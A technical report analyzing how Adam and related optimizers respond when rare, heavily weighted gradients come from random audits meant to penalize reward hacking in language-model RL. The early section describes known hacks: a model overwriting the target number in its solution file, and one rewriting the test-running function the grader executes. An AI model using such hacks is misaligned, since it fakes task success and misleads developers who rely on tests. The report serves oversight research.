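# Adam and other adaptive optimizers when reward gradients are rare and large

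## Randomly audited rewards and how Adam turns gradients into steps

Adam is an algorithm for training neural networks. Training changes a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would grow if each parameter increased. An optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the parameters. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed a rule that also divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. According to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a variant called AdamW has since become the default in many deep learning frameworks.

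Dividing by a gradient's usual size makes sense when it has one. Some training schemes produce gradients that are small on nearly every step and enormous on a few. This happens when developers can check only a small random share of a model's outputs, and scale up the rewards from those checks to make up for the outputs they skipped. The scaling makes the average gradient correct, but the average step may still be wrong because Adam's step is not proportional to the gradient.

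### Why trusted checks are scarce

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling responses, giving each a reward, and making the highly rewarded ones more likely. Because every sampled response needs a reward, developers usually rely on cheap automatic checks, such as unit tests. Models learn to earn reward from flaws in these checks without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two known examples. In one, the model has to combine given numbers into a target number, and it learns to overwrite the target in its own solution file so that the test passes. In the other, the model writes its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the grader executes that version.

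A better check usually exists, such as the full test suite or an expert who reads the answer, but running it on every response costs too much. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed objectives that are "too expensive to evaluate frequently" among five practical research problems, under the name of scalable supervision. A forum post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this expense is the central difficulty. According to the post, humans could eventually understand almost any single action of an AI system if they spent long enough on it, but the system takes so many actions that the budget for each is small. For example, when an AI fixes a bug and submits the new code, a proper review means understanding parts of the code base, the tests that the AI added and perhaps the whole record of its work. The post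 also raises the possibility that larger models will learn more from each label, in which case the best plan might be to buy far fewer labels and spend far more on each, making trusted checks even rarer.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers who use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can't in general rely on the automatic check alone, however cleverly they analyze its output. Suppose two worlds have the same check, but every response that passes is correct in the first world and some are wrong in the second. The rewards are the same in both worlds, so with the same random choices the two training runs produce the same responses, gradients and updates. No monitor that reads only the training record can distinguish the two worlds, no matter how long the record is. Someone who knows more about the task may still be able to rule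 one out, but that knowledge has to come from outside the check.

An audit supplies it. An audit here means an expensive, trusted check of a randomly chosen output, whose result enters the reward.

### Dividing by the audit probability

Suppose the cheap check gives a response the reward a, and the trusted check would give it c. The training program audits the response with probability p. If no audit takes place, the reward stays at a. If one does, the reward becomes a + (c − a)/p, so that the correction is 1/p times as large as it would be if every response got an audit. Two lines of algebra show what this buys and what it costs:

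Average reward: (1 − p)·a + p·[a + (c − a)/p] = c

Mean square of the correction: p·[(c − a)/p]² = (c − a)²/p

The first line shows the advantage of random audits, which is that the reward is unbiased. On average, a response receives exactly the reward that auditing everything would have given it. The drawback, shown in the second line, is that auditing half as often doubles the mean square of the correction. Auditing one response in a hundred multiplies it by a hundred compared with auditing every response.

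This is inverse-probability weighting, which Li and colleagues trace to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work on survey sampling. In one of their two environments, a hack that passes the test earns 1.2, its trusted reward is −0.8, and p is 0.28. A caught hack therefore receives 1.2 − 2/0.28, or about −5.9, which is a fairly small penalty. At p = 0.01, the same formula gives −198.8.

The same construction appears in evaluation. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) estimates how well an AI agent performs by predicting a score for each episode and adding, for the episodes that a human audits, the prediction error divided by the audit probability. The estimate is exactly unbiased even when the predictions are bad, if the evaluator fixes the audit probabilities in advance and draws the audits independently. A few huge terms only make the estimate noisier because the evaluator sums all the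 terms into one number, whereas a training program feeds each term to an optimizer as it arrives, which causes the problems discussed in the rest of this report.

The guarantee depends on random audits. If an auditor checks only suspicious responses, dividing by the audit probability cannot restore the contribution of a hack that looked innocent, so Moya and colleagues exclude passing responses with zero audit probability from their result. The guarantee also covers only averages, and penalties with the same average can differ in effect. In the experiments in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), frequent mild penalties worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected size.

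### From rewards to gradients to SGD steps

A reward has to become a gradient before an optimizer can use it. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces response y, and r(y) for its reward. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all responses. Differentiating it with respect to the parameters, and using the identity ∇π = π·∇log π, gives

∇(expected reward) = average over sampled responses of r(y)·∇log π(y)

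In the policy gradient, the vector ∇log π(y), called the score, points in the direction that makes response y more likely, and the reward scales this vector. In practice, programs replace the reward with an advantage, which is how much better the response did than some baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline.

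The gradient is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by a fixed vector, so an unbiased reward gives an unbiased gradient. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for GRPO. If the advantage is only the reward minus the group mean, random audits with inverse-probability weighting give the same expected gradient as auditing every response that passed the initial check. The result fails if the program also divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO often does, and the average gradient is then wrong before it reaches the optimizer.

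Moya and colleagues use the weighting slightly differently, to estimate how the overall probability of hacking depends on the parameters. They divide each audited hack's score by its audit probability, add up the results, and divide the sum by the total number of responses, audited or not. This estimate is also unbiased. They warn that small audit probabilities produce large weights, so the correction computed from any single batch may not oppose hacking.

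SGD preserves the average. Its rule is

θ ← θ − α·g

where θ is a parameter, g its gradient and α the learning rate, a small positive number. (Optimizers minimize, so for reinforcement learning the loss is minus the expected reward.) At a given parameter setting the average change is −α times the average gradient, whatever the distribution of g looks like. A gradient 200 times as large produces a step 200 times as large, and this is exactly what the weighting needs: one audited step has to make up for all the steps on which the hack went unpunished. The steps can be extremely noisy, and a big enough jump may land the model somewhere bad. But their direction is right on average.

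### The Adam update

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. The first moment m averages the gradient, and the second moment v averages its square. Both start at zero. At step t the program computes

```
m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g
v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²
m̂ = m / (1 − β1^t)
v̂ = v / (1 − β2^t)
θ ← θ − α·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

β1 and β2 are the fractions of the old averages that Adam keeps at each step. Kingma and Ba recommended β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999, α = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The ε term is mainly there to prevent division by zero.

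A squared gradient enters v with weight 1 − β2, and the weight then shrinks by the factor β2 at every step. So v averages over roughly 1/(1 − β2) steps, which we can call its memory length. With β2 = 0.999, the memory length is 1000 steps, after which a gradient still has about 37% of its original weight. For m, with β1 = 0.9, it is only 10 steps. People who train language models vary β2. Li and colleagues used 0.99 in one environment and 0.999 in the other, which gives memory lengths of 100 and 1000 steps, but their runs of 40 and 80 updates were shorter than either memory length.

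The third and fourth lines are the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early on. If the gradient's distribution isn't changing, the expected value of v at step t is the true mean square times 1 − β2^t, and dividing by that factor corrects the bias. At the first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so the parameter moves by almost exactly α in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign, whether the gradient was 1 or 199.

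Kingma and Ba presented this invariance to gradient scale as a strength. If every gradient is multiplied by 100, the factor cancels between m̂ and √v̂, so nobody has to retune the learning rate when the scale of the loss changes. But inverse-probability weighting multiplies only the corrections on audited steps, so its factor doesn't cancel.

Kingma and Ba also pointed out that Adam's steps have a limited length. In their extreme case, the gradient is zero at every step until it turns nonzero late in training. The step is then α·(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2), about 3.2α with the recommended settings, again regardless of the gradient's size. They gave this as the upper bound, which is a little too low because a run of gradients that grows geometrically can produce a step of about 7.3α, as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows. Either way, Adam moves at most a few α where SGD would move 199α. Kingma and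 Ba describe the limit as a region of trust around the current parameters, beyond which the current gradient doesn't carry enough information. Such a limit is sensible for ordinary noise, but an audit is an unusual case in which the outlier is the most reliable information in the whole run.

"Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" calls m̂/√v̂ a signal-to-noise ratio, while noting that it uses the term somewhat loosely. When gradients point in inconsistent directions, the ratio is small and Adam takes short steps. The paper describes this as desirable because the true direction is then uncertain.

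The mathematical difficulty comes entirely from dividing by √v̂. The average m is linear in the gradients, like SGD's step, so if Adam moved by α·m̂, the argument for SGD would still apply, with a short delay. But v depends on the same gradients as m, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Li and colleagues note that their result on expected gradients doesn't extend to parameter steps under adaptive optimizers or gradient clipping, because those steps are nonlinear in the gradient. Clipping shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit, and many programs do it before applying Adam. Moya and colleagues also list Adam and clipping among the ways practical training departs from their theory.

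Several related optimizers also divide by a measure of gradient size. The simplest is RMSProp, which predates Adam. It keeps v but has no m or bias correction, and moves by α·g/(√v + ε). The textbook *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) presents Adam as roughly RMSProp combined with momentum (the running average m), with bias correction for both. A version of RMSProp with momentum divides each gradient by the √v from the same step and then averages the results, whereas Adam averages the gradients first and then divides by the current √v̂. AdaGrad divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so no gradient's contribution to the sum decays.

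AdamW changes how the program keeps parameters from growing too large. The traditional way is to add a penalty proportional to θ² to the loss. Under Adam the gradient of that penalty passes through m and v like everything else, so a parameter with a large v gets a weaker pull toward zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the pull out of the gradient and applied it directly:

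θ ← θ − α·λ·θ − α·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

with λ often around 0.01. The gradient part is the same as Adam's, so whatever the division does to an audit signal under Adam it also does under AdamW. One small difference is that a large v now shrinks the gradient part of the step and leaves the decay at full strength.

### Two kinds of sparsity

Adam has a reputation for handling rare gradients well. Kingma and Ba say that it suits "very noisy and/or sparse gradients", and they tested it on movie reviews from IMDB. They represented each review by which of the 10,000 most frequent words it contained, and trained a simple classifier with one weight per word and class. AdaGrad beat SGD with momentum by a large margin, and Adam did about as well as AdaGrad.

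Dividing by √v helps with rare words because v is small for parameters that rarely get a gradient. The weights of a rare word have a gradient of zero (apart from any penalty term) whenever the word is absent. If the word appears on a share q of the steps, each time with gradient h, the average gradient is qh and the root mean square is √q·h. Adam therefore moves the weight at a speed of about √q·α when both running averages are near their long-run values. With q = 0.01, SGD trains the rare word at 1% of the speed of a weight whose gradient is h on every step, while Adam trains it at about 10%.

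An audit signal arrives rarely, but unlike the signal from a rare word, it acts on parameters that the cheap reward also pushes on at every step. Both signals share one v for each parameter. An audit's large squared gradient raises v, and between audits the parameters still receive the cheap reward's gradient, which may well point the other way. The IMDB result is therefore evidence about signals that have their own parameters, and only weak evidence about audits. A real language model presumably lies somewhere in between, with some parameters that matter mostly for hacking and many that matter for everything. How far the benefit for rare words carries over depends on that mixture.

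### The running example

A single parameter θ, the model's tendency to exploit a flawed check, is enough to show the conflict. The flawed reward contributes a gradient of −1 on every step, and an optimizer that follows it will raise θ. The trusted reward penalizes exploitation, so auditing every step would add +2 to the gradient, for a total of +1. If only a random 1% of steps are audited (p = 0.01), inverse-probability weighting turns the +2 into 2/p = 200. The gradient is then −1 on 99% of steps and +199 on the other 1%.

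| | Gradient | Average | Mean square | Average SGD step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | −1 always | −1 | 1 | +α |
| Every step audited | +1 always | +1 | 1 | −α |
| 1% of steps audited, weighted | −1 or +199 | +1 | 397 | −α |

The average gradient is +1, so a method that descends the expected loss should lower θ. SGD does, at the same average speed as if every step were audited. θ rises by α about 99 times and then drops by 199α, so it takes around 400 steps for the average movement to exceed the random scatter.

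The example simplifies by treating each training step as either audited or not. Both of Li and colleagues' set-ups sample 256 responses per step. If a program audited each of 256 responses with probability 1%, about 92% of its steps would contain at least one audit, and the gradient would be much less erratic than the one in the table. To get audits on only 1% of steps, it would have to audit about one response in 25,600. So the example describes small batches or very expensive audits.

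If Adam's m and v stayed near their long-run averages, θ would fall by about α/19.9 per step, since the average gradient is 1 and the root mean square is √397, or about 19.9. That is about a twentieth of Adam's speed when every step is audited. For other small audit probabilities, the speed would be about α·√p/2. But m doesn't stay near its average. Its memory is about 10 steps and audits come about 100 steps apart, so most of the time m contains only recent gradients of −1 and Adam raises θ. How far v decays between audits depends on β2. A memory length of 1000 steps covers about ten audits, while a memory length of 100 covers one on average, and more than a third of all stretches of 100 steps contain none. If the memory is short enough, v decays so far between audits that θ rises on average, even though reducing the expected loss requires θ to fall.

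We first need to find out for which combinations of p, β1 and β2, if any, Adam lowers the parameter, and then how fast. We also need to know where it stops. The gradients in the example never change, but in real training they do, because a model that hacks less often gives the audits less to correct. SGD's average step is zero at a stationary point, a parameter setting where the gradient of the expected loss is zero, but Adam's average step can be zero at a different setting.

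## What one large gradient does to Adam's later steps

The audits in the running example arrive at random, and their effects on Adam's moving averages overlap, so it is easier to start with a single audit. Suppose a parameter's gradient has had size 1 for so long that bias correction no longer matters. One gradient R times as large then arrives, and later gradients return to size 1.

Let k count the steps since the large gradient, with k = 0 for the step on which it arrives. After k steps, Adam's update rules give:

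```
large gradient's share of m:  (1 − β1)·β1^k·R
v:                            1 + S·β2^k,   with S = (1 − β2)·R²
```

(Strictly, S should contain R² − 1, but for large R the difference is negligible.)

In the running example, R is 199 and the ordinary gradient is −1, so with β1 = 0.9 an audit takes m from −1 to +19. With β2 = 0.999, v rises from 1 to about 41, so Adam divides by 6.4 and θ falls by 3.0α. With the shorter memory of β2 = 0.95, v rises to about 1,981, so Adam divides by 44.5 and θ falls by only 0.43α, less than half as far as it moves on an ordinary step. In both cases m stays positive for another 28 steps, and θ keeps falling by a smaller amount each time.

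### A ceiling on the total push

Because m is a sum, the part of the movement that comes from the large gradient can be separated from the rest. At step k that part is α times the gradient's share of m, divided by √v. Every term in v is positive, so √v is at least as large as the large gradient's own contribution to it, √(1 − β2)·β2^(k/2)·R. Therefore

push at step k ≤ α · (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) · (β1/√β2)^k

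R has cancelled. For k = 0 this is the limit that Kingma and Ba gave for a single step after a run of zeros. Adding up the steps gives a geometric series, whose sum is

total push ≤ α · (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) · 1/(1 − β1/√β2)

The ceiling is about 5.8α for β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, and about 32α for β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. Weighting an audit by 200 brings the movement very close to the ceiling in both settings, and weighting it by 20,000 would add little more. SGD would move 199α at a weight of 200 and about 100 times as far at 20,000.

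Smaller spikes don't reach the ceiling. If the memory is long, the push is roughly α·R/√(1 + S), which is nearly proportional to R when R is well below the square root of the memory length. That square root is about 32 for β2 = 0.999, so a gradient 10 times the usual size still moves the parameter by about 9.5α. For β2 = 0.95 the square root is only about 4.5, so Adam compresses even modest spikes.

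The series has a finite sum only if β1 is below √β2. Otherwise the large gradient fades from v faster than from m, and Adam divides a still-large m by √v after v has returned to normal. In *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026) proved a lower bound on Adam's step once the spike's share of v has faded. The bound includes the spike's size, R, reduced by a factor of β1 for each step since the spike. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.5, the largest step grows roughly as R^0.7. If β1 is below √β2, they show that no single step can exceed α·(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2)/√(1 − β1²/β2), however large the spike. This limit is the 7.3α mentioned earlier at the default settings, and only about 1.2α with β2 = 0.95.

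### The depression of later steps

The large gradient stays in v long after it has left m. While it is there, Adam divides ordinary gradients by more than their usual size. The inflated part of v, S·β2^k, is down to the ordinary level of 1 after

ln S / (−ln β2) steps

For R = 199, v takes about 148 steps to fall to twice its normal value with β2 = 0.95, and about 3,700 with β2 = 0.999. At that point, ordinary steps are still 71% of their normal length.

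The total loss is also easy to calculate. At step k an ordinary gradient moves the parameter by α/√(1 + S·β2^k) instead of α, so the fraction lost is 1 − 1/√(1 + S·β2^k). Approximate the sum over k by an integral and substitute w = √(1 + S·β2^k). The integrand simplifies to 2/(1 + w), up to the factor 1/(−ln β2), and w runs from 1 to √(1 + S). The result is

movement lost = (2/(−ln β2)) · ln((1 + √(1 + S))/2) ordinary steps

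or about 122 steps with β2 = 0.95 and 2,600 with β2 = 0.999. The table adds an intermediate setting and, in the last column, the time that θ in the running example takes to climb back to where it was before the audit.

| β2 (with β1 = 0.9) | Memory length | Ceiling on the push | Steps until the inflated part of v equals the background | Ordinary steps lost | Steps until θ is back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
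| 0.95 | 20 | 5.8α | 148 | 122 | about 80 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10.5α | 600 | 470 | about 140 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 32α | 3,700 | 2,600 | about 190 |
| SGD | none | none (it moves 199α) | – | 0 | 199 |

A longer memory of squared gradients raises the limit on how far one audit can move the parameters, but it also keeps later steps small for longer. The limit grows roughly as the square root of the memory length. Raising β2 from 0.95 to 0.999 lets an audit move the parameters about 5 times as far, but the smaller steps afterward lose the equivalent of 21 times as many ordinary steps.

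Losing these steps can help or hurt, depending on what the parameter was learning. In the running example it helps, because the steps were towards exploiting the flawed check. With β2 = 0.95, a single audit leaves θ about 128α lower than in a run without the audit. Only about 6α of that comes from the audit gradient pushing θ down directly, and the rest comes from the lost steps. Without another audit, though, θ eventually passes its old value and keeps rising. If the check's reward were teaching the parameter something useful, the smaller steps would slow that learning too.

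The last column of the table shows how memory affects the direction of training. With β2 = 0.999, v hardly changes over 190 steps, so Adam divides the audit gradient and the ordinary gradients after it by nearly the same number. The audit therefore keeps almost all of its weight relative to them, as it would under SGD. With β2 = 0.95, the divisor falls from 44.5 to about 5.9 within 80 steps, so a gradient of −1 then moves θ almost eight times as far as it would have on the audited step. The audit's correction offsets only about 80 ordinary steps, which is too few to cover the average gap of 100 steps between audits in the running example, although random spacing and overlap complicate the comparison.

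Two theoretical papers show how much the depression can slow training. *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets the memory length to T, the number of steps in the run, so that a spike's effect on v lasts until training ends. It constructs a one-parameter problem in which a single rare spike raises v and keeps Adam on a slope for a constant fraction of the run. If the variance is bounded, a spike that has probability δ of occurring at some point in the run can be as large as about √(T/δ). A spike of that size leaves about 1/δ in v, which multiplies ordinary steps by about √δ. Rarer spikes can therefore do more damage. However, the spike delays Adam without stopping it when δ is fixed and the learning rate is proportional to 1/√T. The paper proves that the average squared gradient then goes to zero as T grows, with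 probability at least 1 − δ.

*Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (Kim, 2026) studies spikes that recur about once per memory length, M. The objective is a long slope that ends in a flat floor. Most gradients point down the slope and are small, of order 1/√M, while the occasional large one points back up. Since v usually still contains a recent spike, Adam's average progress per step is only of order α/√M. With β1 = 0 and suitably scaled learning rates, Kim proves that Adam has at least an even chance of staying on the slope for the entire run. The average gradient is then at least 1/(2√M). Sign descent, which uses only each gradient's sign and has no memory, reaches the floor early with the same learning rate and brings the average down to order 1/M.

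Kim's spikes are noise that points the wrong way, so keeping only their sign helps. In the running example, by contrast, the large gradients from audits point the right way and the small gradients point the wrong way, so sign descent would raise θ on 99% of steps.

### What ε changes

So far ε has played no part, since the default of 10⁻⁸ is negligible next to gradients of size 1. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Coordinatewise Epsilon for Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, write the total displacement with ε included, for one gradient of size A preceded and followed by zeros:

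total = α · Σ (1 − β1)·β1^k·A / (√(1 − β2)·β2^(k/2)·A + ε)

Every denominator is at least ε, so the total can't exceed α·A/ε. This second ceiling is proportional to A and holds even if β1 is above √β2. If ε is much larger than the square-root term, the total is almost exactly α·A/ε, the displacement SGD would produce with a learning rate of α/ε. The audit then keeps its full weight, and the depression disappears because v no longer affects the steps.

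When ε dominates the denominator, Adam largely loses the per-parameter scaling that is the reason for using it. Kim and Fan point out that the denominators are then almost the same for all parameters, whatever their v. A single ε is also hard to choose because it has the same units as the gradient, so a value that is negligible for one parameter may dominate for another whose gradients are a thousand times smaller.

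### When v is out of date

The effect of a second large gradient depends on how much of the first is still in v. Suppose two audits come 100 steps apart. With β2 = 0.95, the first has left only about 12 in v, which is negligible compared with the 1,980 that the second adds, so the second audit pushes θ by the full 5.8α. With β2 = 0.999, v is still about 37 and rises to 76, so the second audit pushes θ by about 23α instead of the full 31α.

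The opposite problem arises when v has become too small. R measures a gradient against the parameter's usual gradients, so if those have shrunk almost to nothing, even a moderate gradient counts as a huge spike and can produce a step as large as the ceiling allows. *Adafactor* (Shazeer and Stern, 2018), which introduced a variant of Adam that needs less memory, described both problems. It reported that with β2 = 0.999, v is out of date, which makes steps larger or smaller than intended. To limit the large steps, Shazeer and Stern used update clipping, which computes the root mean square of the update over a whole weight matrix, before multiplying by the learning rate, and scales the update down if the result exceeds a threshold d. With β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999, if every entry of the matrix had a spike at once, the step could be as large as 31.6 learning rates without clipping. Setting d = 1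 would reduce it to one learning rate.

*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) called an out-of-date v the "stuck-in-the-past" scenario and recommended StableAdamW, which adds Adafactor's update clipping to AdamW. Adafactor had fallen out of favor because it did worse than AdamW at scale. The paper also considered Lion, which doesn't divide by v and so can't have this problem. Lion beat AdamW on small models but did slightly worse on the largest one tested.

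*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traced sudden jumps in the training loss to a v that had become too small. Its simplest case is the loss θ²/2, whose gradient is θ, with no noise. As θ approaches zero, the gradient shrinks and so does v, which makes the effective learning rate, α/√v, grow. Above a threshold of 2·(1 + β1)/(1 − β1), or 38 for β1 = 0.9, each step overshoots by more than the last. The gradients then start to grow, but v consists almost entirely of old values and continues to decay. In a run with β2 = 0.99, the effective learning rate crossed the threshold at step 782, and v only began to recover at step 845. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, v kept up with the gradient, and the loss oscillated mildly.

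Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. An 8-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on 900,000 synthetic sequences, had seven loss spikes. Before each one, v in the embedding and in part of the attention layers was multiplied by 0.999003 per step. This is almost exactly the β2 of 0.999, so the current gradients were adding almost nothing. Retraining with β2 = 0.9 reduced the spikes. Lowering β2 from 0.999 also made spikes less frequent in a model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. In a small network, raising ε to 0.1 just as a spike began suppressed it. The theory covers only the one-parameter quadratic, and they acknowledge that the shape of the loss probably contributes too in large models.

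Bai and colleagues note that many recent language-model projects use a β2 of 0.95 or lower. This is a sensible way to protect against loss spikes, but by the calculation above it also cuts the total update from an isolated audit from 32α to 5.8α. A developer who adopts this common setting for stability probably doesn't know that it removes most of the audit's direct effect.

In reinforcement learning, gradients can also jump and stay large, because the objective changes whenever the model collects new data. In *Adam on Local Time*, Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) worked out how Adam responds when a gradient suddenly becomes k times as large and stays that way. For very large k and the default settings, the first step after the jump is 3.2 times the learning rate, the same as after a run of zeros. By their formula, the steps keep growing, to about 6.6 times the learning rate after twelve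 steps, before v catches up with the larger gradients. They say this is why reinforcement learning programs commonly set ε to 10⁻⁵.

The measured jumps were much smaller. In agents trained on a survival game, Craftax-Classic, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the gradient norm rose by about 29% after each change of objective. Resetting the step counter t in Adam's bias correction at each change, while keeping m and v, still improved results. With another algorithm, DQN, the median score on ten Atari games was 65.7% of human performance with this reset and 28.8% with ordinary Adam. Resetting m and v as well lowered the score to 23.5%, so the old averages were evidently still useful.

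### Removing the spikes

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, looked for gradient spikes in language models trained to predict the next token. They recorded the gradients of models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters over the first 1,000 steps, and counted a gradient as a spike if it was more than 50 times its average size. Spikes appeared in both model families and both datasets they examined, and some were 1,000 times the typical size. The spikes tended to come just before small bumps in the loss.

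Huang and colleagues simulated gradients with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1 and inserted a single gradient of 10. Adam's first moment took about 50 steps to recover, and its second moment was still inflated after more than 200. The formulas above predict this. The inserted gradient is about 30 times the root mean square of the others, so S is about 0.9 and the spike nearly doubles v. The excess then fades over roughly a thousand steps.

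In the SPAM paper, setting the spiked gradients to zero lowered the perplexity of a 60-million-parameter model, meaning it predicted text better. The paper's optimizer, also called SPAM, changes Adam in two ways. It resets m and v to zero every 500 steps and warms the learning rate up again over the next 150 steps. It also clips any gradient whose square is more than 5,000 times v, which limits its magnitude to about 71 times √v and preserves its sign.

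| Perplexity by number of parameters | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 34.09 | 24.91 | 18.77 | 16.13 |
| Adam with clipping of the gradient's norm | 33.33 | 24.88 | 18.51 | 15.22 |
| SPAM | 30.46 | 23.36 | 17.42 | 14.66 |

Huang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer, so the comparison looks fair. However, they also cite another group's Adam run that reached 15.56 with 1 billion parameters, and SPAM's gain at that size would be smaller against that run. Part of SPAM's advantage comes from keeping the direction of the spikes. A version that set the spikes to zero scored 30.86 and 23.62 on the two smallest models, slightly worse than clipping them. Very low clipping thresholds also hurt, presumably because they clip gradients that carry real signal.

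These results are good evidence that the spikes in ordinary pretraining do more harm than good. In another experiment, the spikes were deliberate errors, produced by adding noise to 10% of the input values in a weather-forecasting task. SPAM's lead over Adam grew as the noise became more severe.

SPAM's clipping rule depends only on a gradient's size relative to v, so it treats a weighted audit the same way as corrupted data. Suppose an audit in the running example arrives when v has settled back to 1. The square of 199 is 39,601, which is over the threshold of 5,000, so SPAM would cut the gradient to about 71. If this happened at every audit, the average gradient would be 0.99·(−1) + 0.01·71, or about −0.28, instead of +1, and even plain SGD would raise θ. An earlier audit can keep v high enough that the next one isn't clipped, but the reset every 500 steps removes this effect.

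## A rare large gradient that sends Adam the wrong way

With β2 = 0.95, each audit in the running example offsets fewer ordinary steps than usually pass between audits, so Adam seems likely to raise θ in the long run. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) proved in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that this kind of failure is possible.

### The counterexample

Their examples have one parameter, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss at each step is a straight line, so the gradient doesn't depend on x.

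In the simplest version, the gradient is C on every third step and −1 on the other two, with C above 2. The three gradients add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the best value of x is −1. Reddi and colleagues set β1 = 0 and β2 = 1/(1 + C²) and proved that Adam ends up at +1, the worst value allowed. When C = 3, β2 is 0.1. Once v settles into its cycle, x falls by 1.05 learning rates on the step with the large gradient, then rises by 0.76 and 0.97 learning rates on the next two.

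β2 = 0.1 is not used in practice, but a second theorem covers every setting with β1 < √β2, including all the common ones. In its example, the gradient is C once every C steps and −1 otherwise, so the gradients in each cycle sum to +1. If C is large enough for the chosen β1 and β2, Adam still drifts to +1.

The third version is random. At each step, independently of the past, the gradient is

C with probability (1 + δ)/(C + 1), and −1 otherwise

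The mean gradient is δ. For any positive δ and, again, any β1 below √β2, a large enough C makes Adam's average step point the wrong way. The running example has C = 199 and δ = 1, so the large gradient has probability 2/200, or 1%. The theorem doesn't establish whether 199 is large enough, because that depends on β2.

Reddi and colleagues also ran Adam with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99 on gradients of 1010 and −10. The large gradient came once every 101 steps in one run and with probability 0.01 in another. In both runs x went to +1.

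These results contradicted a convergence proof in Kingma and Ba's original paper. The proof assumed, in effect, that the multiplier α/√v never grows, but in these examples it grows as v decays after each large gradient. Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, a variant that uses the largest v so far in the multiplier, which keeps it from growing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, reply that in the counterexample C is chosen after β1 and β2, whereas developers can tune β2 to their problem.

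Adam can go the wrong way even when the large gradient comes every third step and is only about twice the size of the others. In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) proved that Adam fails for every β1 and β2 below 1 on gradients of 2 + δ, −1 and −1 in rotation, if δ is small enough. They extended the result to AdamW and several other optimizers. However, δ can need to be tiny. If the same gradients come in random order and β2 is 0.999, δ must be below about 0.0015, by a short calculation. The mean gradient is then below about 0.0005, while the typical gradient is above 1 in size. A developer would hardly notice a failure on that scale, but rare, heavily weighted audits make the same effect much larger.

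### Why the large gradient counts for less

With β1 = 0, Adam multiplies each gradient by α/√v. Since v includes the square of the current gradient, a large gradient immediately raises v and gets a smaller multiplier than the others.

*AdaShift* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) identified this correlation as the cause of the failure. If β1 is above zero, a gradient keeps moving the parameter through m for a while, so the paper adds up the multipliers that gradient receives over all later steps. In the cyclic example, the large gradient has the smallest total of any gradient in the cycle. In the random example, its expected total is smaller than that of a gradient of −1.

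The effect can also be written as a covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together:

average of m/√v = (average of m) × (average of 1/√v) + covariance of m and 1/√v

The first term on the right always has the correct sign, since the average of m is the average gradient. The covariance is negative, because a recent large gradient makes m high and 1/√v low. Adam goes the wrong way when the covariance outweighs the first term.

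Heilman and Mohanty isolate the covariance in their proof by starting with gradients of 2, −1 and −1, which average zero. The three values of m over a full cycle also add up to zero. The only positive one comes on the step when v is largest, so dividing by √v shrinks it more than the two negative ones, and x rises. Raising the 2 very slightly makes the average gradient positive, but the change is too small to stop x from rising.

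### The average step in the running example

For β1 = 0, we can compute the average step from two multipliers, one for ordinary gradients and one for audits. The second moment after a step is

v = 1 + 39,600 · (1 − β2) · (sum of β2^k over all audits so far, where k is the audit's age in steps)

The table gives the average of 1/√v over the random times of past audits, separately for steps with and without an audit. The last column combines the two averages. For β2 = 0.95, for example, θ rises by 0.99 × 0.324 and falls by 0.01 × 199 × 0.021 on average per step, in units of the learning rate.

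| β2 (with β1 = 0) | Memory length | Multiplier for a gradient of −1 | Multiplier for a gradient of +199 | Average change in θ per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | +0.98α (wrong way) |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.324 | 0.021 | +0.28α (wrong way) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.072 | 0.037 | −0.003α (almost no movement) |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.049 | −0.046α (right way) |
| approaching 1 | unlimited | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.050α (right way) |

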